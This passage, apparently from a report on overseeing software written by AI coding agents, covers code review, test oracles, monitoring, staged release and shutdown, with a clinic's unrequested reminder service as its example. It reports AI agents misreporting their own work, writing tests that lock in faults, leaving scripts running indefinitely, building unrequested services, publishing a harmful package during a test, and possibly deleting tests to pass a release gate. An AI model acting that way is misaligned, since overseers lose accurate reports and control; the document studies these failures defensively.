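A second agent can read all 20,000 lines and costs little compared with 67 hours of a developer's time. It is a good first filter for coding mistakes. In the Bun port, the reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, which made them less likely to adopt the author's mistaken assumptions. Kang similarly bars agents that write code from approving their own deployments.

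How much a second agent adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose the writing agent's own checks miss 20% of faults and the reviewer also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If both run on the same model and overlook the same things, as many as 20% could get past, in which case the second review would make people more confident without catching any more faults. Using a model from another provider may help, though two companies' models can still miss the same faults.

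Like any automatic check, a reviewing agent needs the operator's rules. If the clinic had told the agent only that the reminder service was meant to cut missed appointments, the agent might have found the service well written and well suited to its purpose.

### Code that nobody reads

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can, and that compulsory human review of most changes is hard to defend on technical grounds. It would keep people for long-lasting design decisions, for security-critical code in regulated systems, and for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given.

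The last exception is broader than it may seem. For example, the clinic would not have written down that a text message must not reveal to a patient's family that the patient is seeing a doctor. The argument is also weaker for some goals of review than for others. *Beyond Code Generation* lists knowledge transfer and ownership among those goals, alongside finding defects. An agent may find the defects, but the clinic's staff won't learn anything from the review unless they read the code too.

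One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed compares agents to compilers. Programmers once checked compilers' output because they didn't trust it, and nearly all of them stopped after compilers proved reliable. Agents might prove reliable too, but the comparison is limited because a compiler translates a complete and precise text, whereas an agent fills in whatever a request leaves out. For example, nobody had told the clinic's agent who should be able to read the database.

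Meta already merges many changes that no person has read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the growing volume of code. Over a year, the average change from human developers roughly doubled in length, and each developer submitted 51% more changes, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of that increase. As a result, each developer submitted about three times as many lines. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for review.

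The company's system, RADAR, makes a change written by an AI tool pass several checks before it merges without human review:

1. The source must be eligible. For one important kind of automated tool, this means no production incidents in the past 60 days, few reverts and few rejections by people. Some code is always excluded, including code subject to financial reporting rules.
2. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. Tools with a good record can use this route for the safest 50% of changes, and other AI tools for the safest 20%.
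3. A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding a log message.
4. The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of that difference could come from selection, because RADAR is designed to pick changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. A fair test would compare them with equally safe changes that people had reviewed. Adams and colleagues, who work for Meta, say their estimate is not causal. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true, since a 100% cut would bring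 it to zero.

The results still show that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of routine changes this way without an obvious rise in incidents. They are weak evidence for leaving a new product's code unread, because RADAR depends on a record of similar changes and on recognising types of edit that are usually harmless. The clinic's reminder service had no such record, handled personal data and introduced a new way of contacting patients, so a system like RADAR should have sent it to a person for review.

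Leaving code unread is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and the operator can undo it. Examples are a prototype that uses invented data and is accessible only to its maker, a script that will run once on a copy, and repetitive edits of a kind that has gone well many times. One recommendation is that organisations keep track of the code that people no longer look at and decide in advance which changes may skip human review, because otherwise the choice tends to fall to whoever is busiest that day.

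### Reviewing a product nobody specified

An ordinary reviewer starts with the changed lines, because someone decided earlier that the change was worth making. Nobody had made that decision about the reminder service. The practice manager would have needed to start much further back and leave the code until last:

1. Should it exist? She would ask what problem it solves, whether the clinic already sends reminders, whether patients would want them and who would look after the service. If the answer is no, she can shut it down without reading anything.
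2. What data does it hold? Sending a reminder takes a phone number and an appointment time. It does not take the reason for the visit, and perhaps the numbers could stay in the clinic's existing system instead of going into a new database.
3. Who and what has access? She would list everyone who can read the database and everything the service's keys allow it to do. Then she or a technician would try to open the database from outside the clinic without logging in.
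4. What does it do to people outside? She would read the exact message, check how often it goes out, and find out what happens when a number has changed hands, an appointment has been cancelled or a patient asks for the texts to stop.
5. Is the code sound? Only now does anyone need to read it, starting with the parts that choose the recipients, control access and delete old data.

The early questions are quick to answer, and a "no" to any of them can make the rest unnecessary. Suppose the service has 2,400 lines of code. Reading all of it at 300 lines an hour would take eight hours, which would be wasted if the clinic then decided it did not want the service. If 150 of those lines choose recipients, control access and delete data, someone can read them in half an hour.

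The third question would have been the most likely to prevent the leak. The fault was in the database's configuration, which may not have been in the code, so a programmer could have spent the whole day reading 2,400 correct lines without finding it. Even someone who could barely program could have found it in ten minutes by trying the address in a browser.

The first question is harder to answer honestly when the product already works. Lyu and colleagues note that agents can turn a vague requirement into a large amount of plausible code before the developer has settled what they want. A manager who sees a finished reminder service on Monday is no longer choosing freely among ways to reduce missed appointments. She could write down what she would have asked for before looking at what the agent made, then compare the two. The comparison would also help her spot anything the agent added. In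 Balepur and colleagues' experiment, one student's agent styled the game board in ways the task did not require. A reviewer who only checks that a product works has no reason to question such extras.

A larger organisation would need a second person for some of these steps. The practice manager can judge whether patients would welcome a text, but she may not know how to test access to a database. A programmer has the opposite problem. If only one of them reviews the service, the other's questions may go unasked, and the approval won't show that they were missed.

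### Signs that review has become a formality

An approval on the record does not establish that anyone looked closely, but habits leave traces. A team might worry if it notices several of these:

- Approvals rise while comments don't. In He and colleagues' company, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.
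- People approve changes faster than anyone could read them. Approving 3,000 lines in four minutes means reading 750 lines a minute.
- Reviewers hardly ever ask for changes. Kang recommends tracking both how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the work.
- Comments become sparse relative to the amount of code. *Comprehension Audits* found that human comments per thousand lines were falling, and treats this as suggestive of reduced attention.
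- Outsiders have an easier time than regulars. *On Autopilot?* found that when people worked with AI, contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Without AI it was the other way round.
- Nobody who approved a change can say what it does, what data it uses or how to turn it off.

Fast merging alone is a poor warning sign. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. The faster merging may be because agents get easier tasks. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merge.

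Teams can also test their own reviewers. A manager could ask the reviewer of a recently approved change what would happen if a particular part of it failed, much as Balepur and colleagues questioned their students. Or the manager could tell reviewers that some changes over the coming month will contain a deliberate fault, put ten such changes through review in a private copy of the system, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they approve eight of the ten, the team should stop treating its approvals as a safeguard.

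## Testing and monitoring software that nobody has read

When nobody has read the code, people have to judge a program by what it does. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei et al., 2025) treats this as a defining feature of vibe coding. This kind of testing works for anything a person can see. The practice manager could have booked an appointment under her own name and waited for the text message, but she could not have seen whether strangers were able to read the database or whether last night's backup would restore. To find out, she would have needed more software, which somebody would also have had to check.

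### A healthcare platform built without a programmer

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who runs a whole platform on code that nobody has read. The platform handles note-taking, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice, with access control, backups and audits in the background. A coding agent wrote it because she had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

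She did not plan her method in advance but added to it as things went wrong. Over time, changes came to follow this route:

1. At the start of a session, the building agent reads a rulebook, the current task lists and written procedures for recurring jobs. The agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so past lessons reach it this way.
2. The operator describes the feature she wants, and approves or revises the agent's approach before it writes any code.
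3. The project's tests run on the change.
4. A separate agent reviews the change in a fresh session, without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote it.
5. The change goes to staging, where the operator tries it herself.
6. It reaches production only if she explicitly approves it.

She could also order wider audits by fresh agents. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers. Agents could propose new lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep.

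The agents could work with test data and the staging system, but file permissions and the platform's design blocked their access to production data. This restriction is probably the strongest part of the arrangement. Like giving the clinic's agent a copy of the records without phone numbers, it protects patients even if an agent ignores its instructions or a reviewer misses a mistake.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside references that nobody had consulted when writing the checks. These were two lists of common security risks from the OWASP Foundation, a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, and relevant parts of the US security rule for health data. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

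That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it does not prove that the platform is secure or complies with the law. A check can miss the problem it was written to detect, and an attacker could use any of the 15 uncovered items. The references are also public, so the models may have learned from them in training. If so, the agents may have been repeating standard advice, and the match is weaker evidence about the operator's method.

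### How her checks failed

Several backup monitors checked only whether intermediate events had occurred, and none of those events established that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without producing a failure message. One report left checks that had sent in no results out of its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

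Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents. An operator can put them as questions about any check:

| Question | For the clinic's reminder service |
|---|---|
| Does it observe the outcome, or only something that usually goes with it? | Try to read the database from outside without logging in. Looking up whether a setting says "private" is not enough. |
| Is there evidence that it ran? | Record when each check last finished, and alert someone if that was more than a day ago. |
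| Do missing and empty results stay visible? | Show "no result" separately. If the service finds nobody to text before a fully booked Tuesday, treat that as a fault. |
| What can it do if it is wrong? | Let it pause the texts or block outside access to the database, but not delete or change records. |

A monitor that can only send an alert does little good at 3 a.m. if nobody reads the alert until morning. If the monitor blocks outside access on a false alarm, the clinic might miss a few hours of reminders, but waiting for a person during a real leak could expose every number. Automatic action therefore makes sense when the clinic can easily reverse it. The repair on the healthcare platform was worse because it interfered with real work and kept repeating.

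### A pass rate that leaves out missing checks

Suppose the clinic has 100 checks that should run every night. One night, 20 of them never report, and 76 of the other 80 pass. If the pass rate is calculated only from the results received, it is 76 ÷ 80, or 95%. But only 76% of the checks are known to have passed. The true rate would be 96% if all the missing checks would have passed, so the reported 95% is close to the best case.

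The pass rate can also rise when more checks break. If the four failing checks crash and stop reporting too, it becomes 76 ÷ 76, or 100%, even though nothing has been fixed.

The remedy is to keep a fixed list of the checks that should run and to report all three numbers: 76 passed, 4 failed, 20 gave no result. The building agent should not be able to edit that list, since it could easily hide a failure by deleting the check. Even a complete count treats all checks as equal, but the clinic should worry more about one failed check on access to the database than about 20 on the layout of its messages.

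### Who decides what the right answer is

A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the correct one. The source of the correct result is called the test's oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle is called the test-oracle problem. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) notes that the problem matters more now that non-experts rely on AI-generated code they cannot validate themselves.

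Suppose a patient cancels Thursday's appointment on Wednesday morning, and the service texts her a reminder that afternoon anyway. A test can catch this only if someone has decided that a cancelled appointment should produce no message. If the agent takes the expected result from its own code, the test will treat the unwanted message as correct and pass.

Running every line of the code does not solve this. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined bugs in software libraries for language models. In 25.9% of cases, tests had run all the faulty lines and still missed the bug because their oracles were wrong or too weak. Reporting 100% coverage, meaning that the tests run every line, therefore does not show that they check the results properly.

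In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model writes tests that protect a fault. They took 145 real pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three established open-source projects, and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Then they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

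Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would fail when somebody fixed the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made a function's default use raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Of the tests that passed only on the faulty code, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues studied. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the new tests revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Ordinary test generators would have discarded these, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they are given.

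The faults were artificial, the model was small, and the procedure pushed it towards tests that pass. A stronger agent that knows what the program is for might do better. One way to help it is to hide the code while it decides what the correct result is. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) does this, giving the model the inputs and a written description of the task. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, five models wrote oracles from requirements alone, and the oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. But that study covers only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement after looking at the fix, so the requirements already contained the rules that mattered.

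Nobody at the clinic had written down such a rule. The practice manager could write several without knowing how to program: no texts after a cancellation, no texts before 8 a.m., and no mention of which doctor the patient is seeing. An agent that has not seen the service's code could then turn her rules into tests.

### Testing a test by planting a fault

The healthcare platform's operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had specific failures recreated and confirmed that the matching checks failed. Mutation testing automates this approach by making many small changes to a program and counting how many the tests catch.

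The clinic could test its monitoring by hand in an afternoon, using a private copy of the service and invented patients. Someone would open the database to the public, stop the backup job, and make the service ignore cancellations, one at a time, to see whether each fault sets off an alarm. After each trial they would remove the fault and make sure the check passes again, because a check that always fails would also seem to catch every fault. They should also switch off one of the monitors and see whether anybody notices.

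Even established projects have tests that miss many faults. The existing tests caught 58.6% of the faults that Charoosaei and colleagues planted in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Some of the missed faults made no real difference to the program. But the researchers' figures imply that the existing tests missed a fault that another test could expose in at least 17% of cases in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas. The projects' tests are probably better than these rates suggest, because the researchers chose changes that the tests did not fully cover.

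A planted fault tests a check only against a failure that somebody has imagined. Outside lists such as OWASP's can suggest others.

### How often agents write code that works but is not secure

Agents routinely write code that passes functional tests but has security flaws attackers can exploit. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 security flaws in real projects. In each task, an agent must rebuild part of a program, from a few lines to thousands, using a description that does not mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the result works and replay an attack against the running program.

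The six agents in the study produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

These results don't show how much ordinary software is insecure, because every task comes from a place where a real project had a security flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured hard tasks when drawing from public flaws. But code that passes may still have other holes, since *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that benchmarks of this kind use prepared attacks aimed at one expected weakness. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max took part and also helped to write the tests and descriptions. It finished in the middle of the field, so there is little reason to suspect that this gave it an advantage.

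The agents avoided some types of flaw far more often than others. They avoided memory-handling errors in about a third of attempts, but kept programs from revealing data they should withhold in only about one of 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer includes memory checks without being asked, whereas the rules on who may see which data are not stated in the description and cannot be inferred from the code.

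Wu and colleagues also reran four agents with one sentence added to request secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others improved by about 16 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The sentence is easy to add, so operators should include it. It hardly helped with withholding data, so operators also need to state who may see which data.

### Blind spots that agents share

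An agent that tests its own code tends to check for the problems it thought of while writing. In one benchmark task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a component that imports uploaded files. It wrote a test with 27 checks, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and extended the test to 33 checks. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer way of reading the files and passed.

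A separate reviewer may have the same blind spots as the builder. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge this possibility for the healthcare platform, where the builder and reviewer both used Anthropic's Claude models. The operator consulted models from other companies only about difficult decisions.

The benchmark gives some idea of how much another company's model might add. Claude Fable 5 secured 113 tasks. Including those secured by GPT-5.6-Sol raises the count to 162, or 36% of all tasks, and including the other four models raises it to 198, or 44%. If the six models' failures had been unrelated, at least one model would have succeeded on about 76% of the tasks. So a second company's model would be worth having, but on more than half of the tasks, none of the six succeeded. The benchmark tested writing code, not reviewing it, and a model may notice a flaw in another's work that it would have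 made itself. Wu and colleagues recommend review by a different model but did not test it.

The builder's own report is even weaker evidence. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, documents how the coding agents misreport their own work. The harness should therefore run the tests and record the results itself.

### Flaws in live applications

Because benchmarks use artificial tasks, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied real applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, found that 984 of them were live web applications, and picked 200 of those at random. AI auditors searched for flaws, and two of the researchers then confirmed each one by examining the code and the live site.

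They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). They found 1,186 flaws in total and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. In 64% of the applications, people could see or do things that should have been off limits. One of these was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a lot of customer information.

Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable applications written by people, so the study cannot show that agents do worse than human programmers. It covers only projects with public code, mostly from users of Claude Code and Lovable, a tool for building apps from descriptions. The evidence is strong within those limits, because two people had to agree that an attacker could exploit each flaw.

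Public records of known flaws give a much lower count. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. Deng and colleagues found 16 times as many flaws in 200 applications. A flaw enters such a count only if someone reports it and someone traces it to an AI tool, which is unlikely for a flaw in a small clinic's reminder service.

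More than half of the flaws broke an unstated security rule, such as the rule that the server must check whether a user may see a record. Another 50 flaws came from work the agent left unfinished. In one application, the login code contained a note to add password checking later, but the agent never added it, so anyone could log in with only a registered email address. Searching the code for such notes before release takes seconds.

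Deng and colleagues then tested what would have helped. They returned projects to the point just before an agent had introduced one of 70 flaws, asked for the same feature again, and repeated this under eight conditions, three times each:

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| The same, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| The same, with added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
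| The same, plus a request to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

In the other three conditions, asking for well-structured code helped slightly, a weaker model did worse, and a stronger model did about as well as the original. Asking the agent to check its own work barely helped, and detailed technical instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them more literally. An operator without training should probably describe what the product must do and avoid technical details they don't fully understand.

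In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw came back, the agent mentioned the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Such a warning should stop the release until someone has dealt with it. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical runs gave differing results, so one secure version is weak evidence that the agent's next version will be secure.

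There is less evidence on agents that also deploy and run what they build. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that most existing benchmarks and defences are still designed for assistants that only make suggestions.

### The exposed Moltbook database

The best-known exposure of this kind was at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its founder said he had not written any of the code. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site stored its data with the database host Supabase and included a Supabase key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. That is normal if the owner has set rules for what someone with the key may read or change, but Moltbook had set none.

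Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found the key within minutes by browsing the site like ordinary users. It let them read and change everything in the database, including private messages, tens of thousands of email addresses, and 1.5 million tokens that could be used to act as the site's agents. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz called it "a very simple exposure" and said the company had found it in many other vibe-coded applications. Wiz has a commercial interest in saying so, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, also discovered the problem before Moltbook fixed it.

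The repair took four attempts. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the first fix, at 23:29, secured some of the exposed tables. Private messages stayed readable until the second fix. Wiz then found that it could still edit any post on the site, and after the third fix it found more exposed tables. The Moltbook team secured the last of them at 01:00.

Ordinary use of the site would not have revealed any of this. A better test is to request each table without logging in and try to both read and change its records. The practice manager's attempt to open the clinic's database in a browser would have revealed a simple leak, but it could have missed a second open table or a permission that let anyone alter appointments.

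### Tools that agents make for themselves

Some agents write small tools during one task and reuse them in later ones, so a flaw can spread to work the tool wasn't made for. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with 25 pairs of tasks. In a typical pair, the agent first had to unpack a harmless archive, for which it might build a tool, and then an archive that could contain a trap. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, averaging 65.5%. Sometimes the tool was flawed. In other cases the agent used a sound tool but skipped a check that the new task required.

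In a separate demonstration, an agent built a tool that searched customer records for a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Testing the tool on customer records might not have exposed the problem, so an operator should test a tool again when its use changes.

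The percentages are rough. Each case changes a percentage by four points, Shao and colleagues designed the cases to expose known kinds of flaw, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the results were safe and was also one of the eight models tested. It had the lowest unsafe rate. It may have been the safest model, but its rate could also be low because it missed the same problems as a judge that it missed when it was tested.

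Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before the agent stores it and having a model check it again before reuse, though they did not test this. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) suggests that the safety-checking tools agents write for themselves may also have security flaws. If the clinic's agent writes the monitor for its own database, the monitor needs its own entry in the register and its own planted fault.

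## Releasing, running and shutting down an agent-built service

A service that passes its tests may still be unfit to release. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, sets three conditions for deployment: evidence that the system can do the job, permission under the law, contracts and the organisation's own policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition does not establish the others. The clinic's reminder service might have worked perfectly even if the clinic had no right to use patients' phone numbers for reminders. If the clinic did have that right, somebody would still have had to decide that fewer missed appointments were worth the risk of a leak.

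### Releasing in steps

The practice manager could have released the service like this:

1. She accepts ownership by putting her name in the register, along with a list of the data the service can reach and the keys it holds.
2. She tries the service in staging with invented patients.
3. A technician tests the way back. Following written instructions and without the agent's help, he switches the service off and confirms that no more messages go out. For later releases, he also restores the previous version.
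4. The service texts five members of staff, then 20 patients, then another 200, then everyone else, with a few days between steps. She decides beforehand what would stop it, such as a single message to the wrong person.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a signed record that a team could attach to a release decision. The record lists the tools an agent has, the data it can reach, its credentials and the approvals it needs. The format is meant for agents, but a similar list would suit the services they build. The practice manager could compare the lists for two releases and see that the new version also reads the reasons for patients' visits.

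Releasing in steps limits how many people a fault reaches, but the early steps are likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 100, there is about an 18% chance that it affects at least one of the first 20 patients and about an 87% chance that it affects at least one of the next 200. Somebody also has to check for faults, because patients who have never had a reminder won't complain when one fails to arrive.

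These steps would not have reduced the leak if the agent had loaded all 1,900 numbers at the start. An open database exposes everything in it, however few patients the service has texted. The clinic should add the data in steps too, loading only 20 numbers for the first 20 patients.

### A person or a rule at the gate

An operator can have a person approve every release, or let software release any version that meets set rules. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority in deployment pipelines, the automated steps that test code and put it live. Data-plane authority covers bounded work inside the pipeline, such as writing a fix or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline itself, including who must approve a release and what triggers a return to the previous version.

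None of the research prototypes and commercial products examined in one paper let an agent change the pipeline's rules without human approval. The paper used hand-picked examples instead of a systematic search and relied partly on vendors' documentation, so there may be exceptions.

On this view, people can keep control of a release gate without approving each release, as when a team chooses to let GitHub's review agent approve changes. The danger comes when an agent can also change the gate's rules, for example by deleting a test that its release would fail.

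Barnes and colleagues suggest that agents could acquire this power gradually. A team might let an agent write fixes, then edit the workflow that tests them, and then adjust the threshold for release. Each extension could seem reasonable at the time. They raise this as an open question and report no case of it. Their distinction also assumes that the agent deploys through a pipeline, which the clinic's agent may not have done.

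In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish a checkpoint, which pauses the work at a fixed step every time, from an escalation, where the agent pauses because it is unsure. In one example, an agent in a public-sector organisation sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the classifier improved, they left that checkpoint out and sent only low-confidence documents to a person.

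It can be sensible for a person to check only the documents the agent is least confident about. Safin and Balta do not report the real error rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the agent would misdirect 20 of 1,000 documents, and 15 of those are among the 100 it is least confident about. A person who checks only those 100 and catches all 15 errors leaves five. A tired person who checks all 1,000 and misses a quarter of the errors also leaves five, after ten times the work.

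A release is riskier to handle this way because one bad version can reach every user at once. An agent can also be confident while breaking a rule nobody gave it, as the clinic's agent may have been with its database. The clinic could require a person's approval for the first release and for any later one that changes the recipients, the data, the access settings or the messages. Other releases, such as routine updates to a code library, could go out without that approval under a rule the agent cannot edit.

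Approval does not make an action reversible, though. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, and suggest adding it through "write staging", in which the agent writes a draft that takes effect only when someone promotes it. The reminder service could put the next day's messages in an outbox each afternoon for a receptionist to send. If the clinic has 60 appointments a day, she would quickly see that a list of 1,900 recipients was wrong. This would take her about a minute a day, although Safin and Balta have not tested their tactics empirically.

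### Finding services that nobody registered

Release procedures don't help with a service that nobody knows about. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show how easily agents leave things running. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had few restrictions and their own virtual machines and email accounts. In one test, a researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. The agent started two scripts that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent pointed out that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the first two running.

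In another test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days, and one of them set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Together they used about 60,000 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of what Listen Labs' agent used on StyleFits, so the charge would have been easy to miss on a bill.

Shapira and colleagues designed these tests to produce endless loops, and the request to keep replying had no natural end, so the results don't show how often agents leave things running in ordinary work. One agent, asked to check for modified files until nothing had changed, stopped after about three minutes. The agents also rarely scheduled work unprompted, although the scheduling software was faulty for part of the study.

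Surveys of AI-built applications give some idea of how much software organisations have online without proper control. The security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Reports disagree about 5,000 of these. Axios says all 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* says all 5,000 were applications built for corporate purposes, but only 2,000 contained sensitive data without basic protection. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* also puts the share exposing sensitive data at 40%, so 2,000 seems the safer number.

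A larger exposure came to light in November. Another security company, Claroc, tested 43,551 addresses of applications that people had published with Grok, the AI assistant from SpaceXSI, which was formed by the merger of SpaceX and xAI. Infobae's *Más de 35.000 aplicaciones creadas con Grok quedaron abiertas a cualquiera* (2026) reports that 37,571 were still online and that 35,578 of those (94.7%) opened without a login. Most of the open applications were harmless, such as games and calculators, but about one in ten held sensitive or internal material.

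SpaceXSI said that applications stay private until their creators choose to share them. However, TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* reports that Claroc found "Anyone with the link" already selected when a user went to publish. If both are true, users could accidentally expose applications they had chosen to publish. The open applications included 24 made by employees of SpaceXSI and its social network X. The company took these down, but Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* reports that it did not take down other users' exposed applications.

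People asked for these applications and published them, so neither survey measures how often agents launch services unasked. Outsiders also can't tell whether an organisation has listed an application in its own register. Both companies sell security, which gives them a reason to publicise large numbers.

Claroc searched databases of DNS lookups, the requests that computers make to find the server behind a web address. The same method can help anyone find their own forgotten services. Each Grok application's name was part of its domain, so opening the application left a record. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* explains that Google's sharing links put the random part after the domain, where DNS does not capture it. Applications from Lovable, Bolt and Replit leave the same trace as Grok's, so an address that is hard to guess is poor protection.

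An operator can search in several places, each of which misses something:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and card statements | Paid hosting, messaging and domain names | Free plans, possibly including the clinic's database |
| Domain records and public logs of website certificates | Addresses under the clinic's own domain | Applications with random names on a platform's domain |
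| Credentials in use | Keys nobody recognises, and when something last used them | Accounts under an employee's personal email address |
| Network traffic | Regular connections from the clinic's computers to unfamiliar services | Services that run entirely elsewhere |
| Scheduled jobs | Scripts that start every day on a computer or cloud account | Jobs in accounts the clinic doesn't know it has |

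The clinic would have done best to start its search with its patient records. The reminder service had to read appointments to know whom to text, so an access log would probably have shown something reading the records at the same time every day, including Sundays. The receptionists might have found the service even sooner if a patient had mentioned a text that none of them had sent.

### Adopt, repair or close

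Whoever finds an unrequested service should first check whether it is harming anyone. If it is, they should cut off the harmful part before discussing its future. The organisation then has three choices.

The organization can adopt the service if it would have approved the idea beforehand, the service is sound, and a named person will own it. The service should still go through the whole release procedure, even if it has been running for weeks. Three weeks without a complaint would not have been evidence that the clinic's database was secure.

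A service is worth repairing when people want it and its faults are clear enough to fix. The owner should keep the faulty part off during the repair and set a deadline after which the service closes for good. Moltbook needed four attempts to secure its database, so the owner should retest the whole service, not just the reported fault.

The organisation should close the service if nobody will own it or nobody can work out what it does. Closing a service also wastes less work than it used to. The agent built the reminder service in a weekend, so the clinic could discard it and ask for a smaller one, with written requirements and a proper mandate.

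People may have come to rely on the service, which is the harder problem. They had no way of knowing that nobody had authorised it, so they shouldn't suffer for the clinic's mistake. The clinic owes them notice of when the service will end, access to any information they put into it, and a substitute wherever a sudden gap could hurt them. When SpaceXSI removed its employees' applications, the links returned "App not found", according to IBTimes UK. That message may be enough for an internal sales plan, but a patient waiting for a reminder needs a better explanation.

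Suppose the reminder service had cut missed appointments from 12% to 8%. With 60 appointments a day, switching it off would mean two or three more missed each day, and perhaps more if patients had stopped writing the times down. Staff could instead phone everyone the day before, which would take two hours at two minutes a call. The clinic could keep this up for a few weeks while it arranged a safer system. Dependence on the reminders is a good reason to continue them, which the clinic can do without the agent's software.

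### The shutdown sequence

Ending an agent's session does not remove what it has made. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a harmful software package that one of the company's models published on a public registry during a misconfigured test. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security software removed it. Anthropic learned of it only when it reviewed its test records in July. Stopping the model after publication would not have taken the package off the registry, and removing the package could not undo its effects on those systems.

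A shutdown therefore has to deal with the service, its data and its accounts as well as the agent. This order works for most services:

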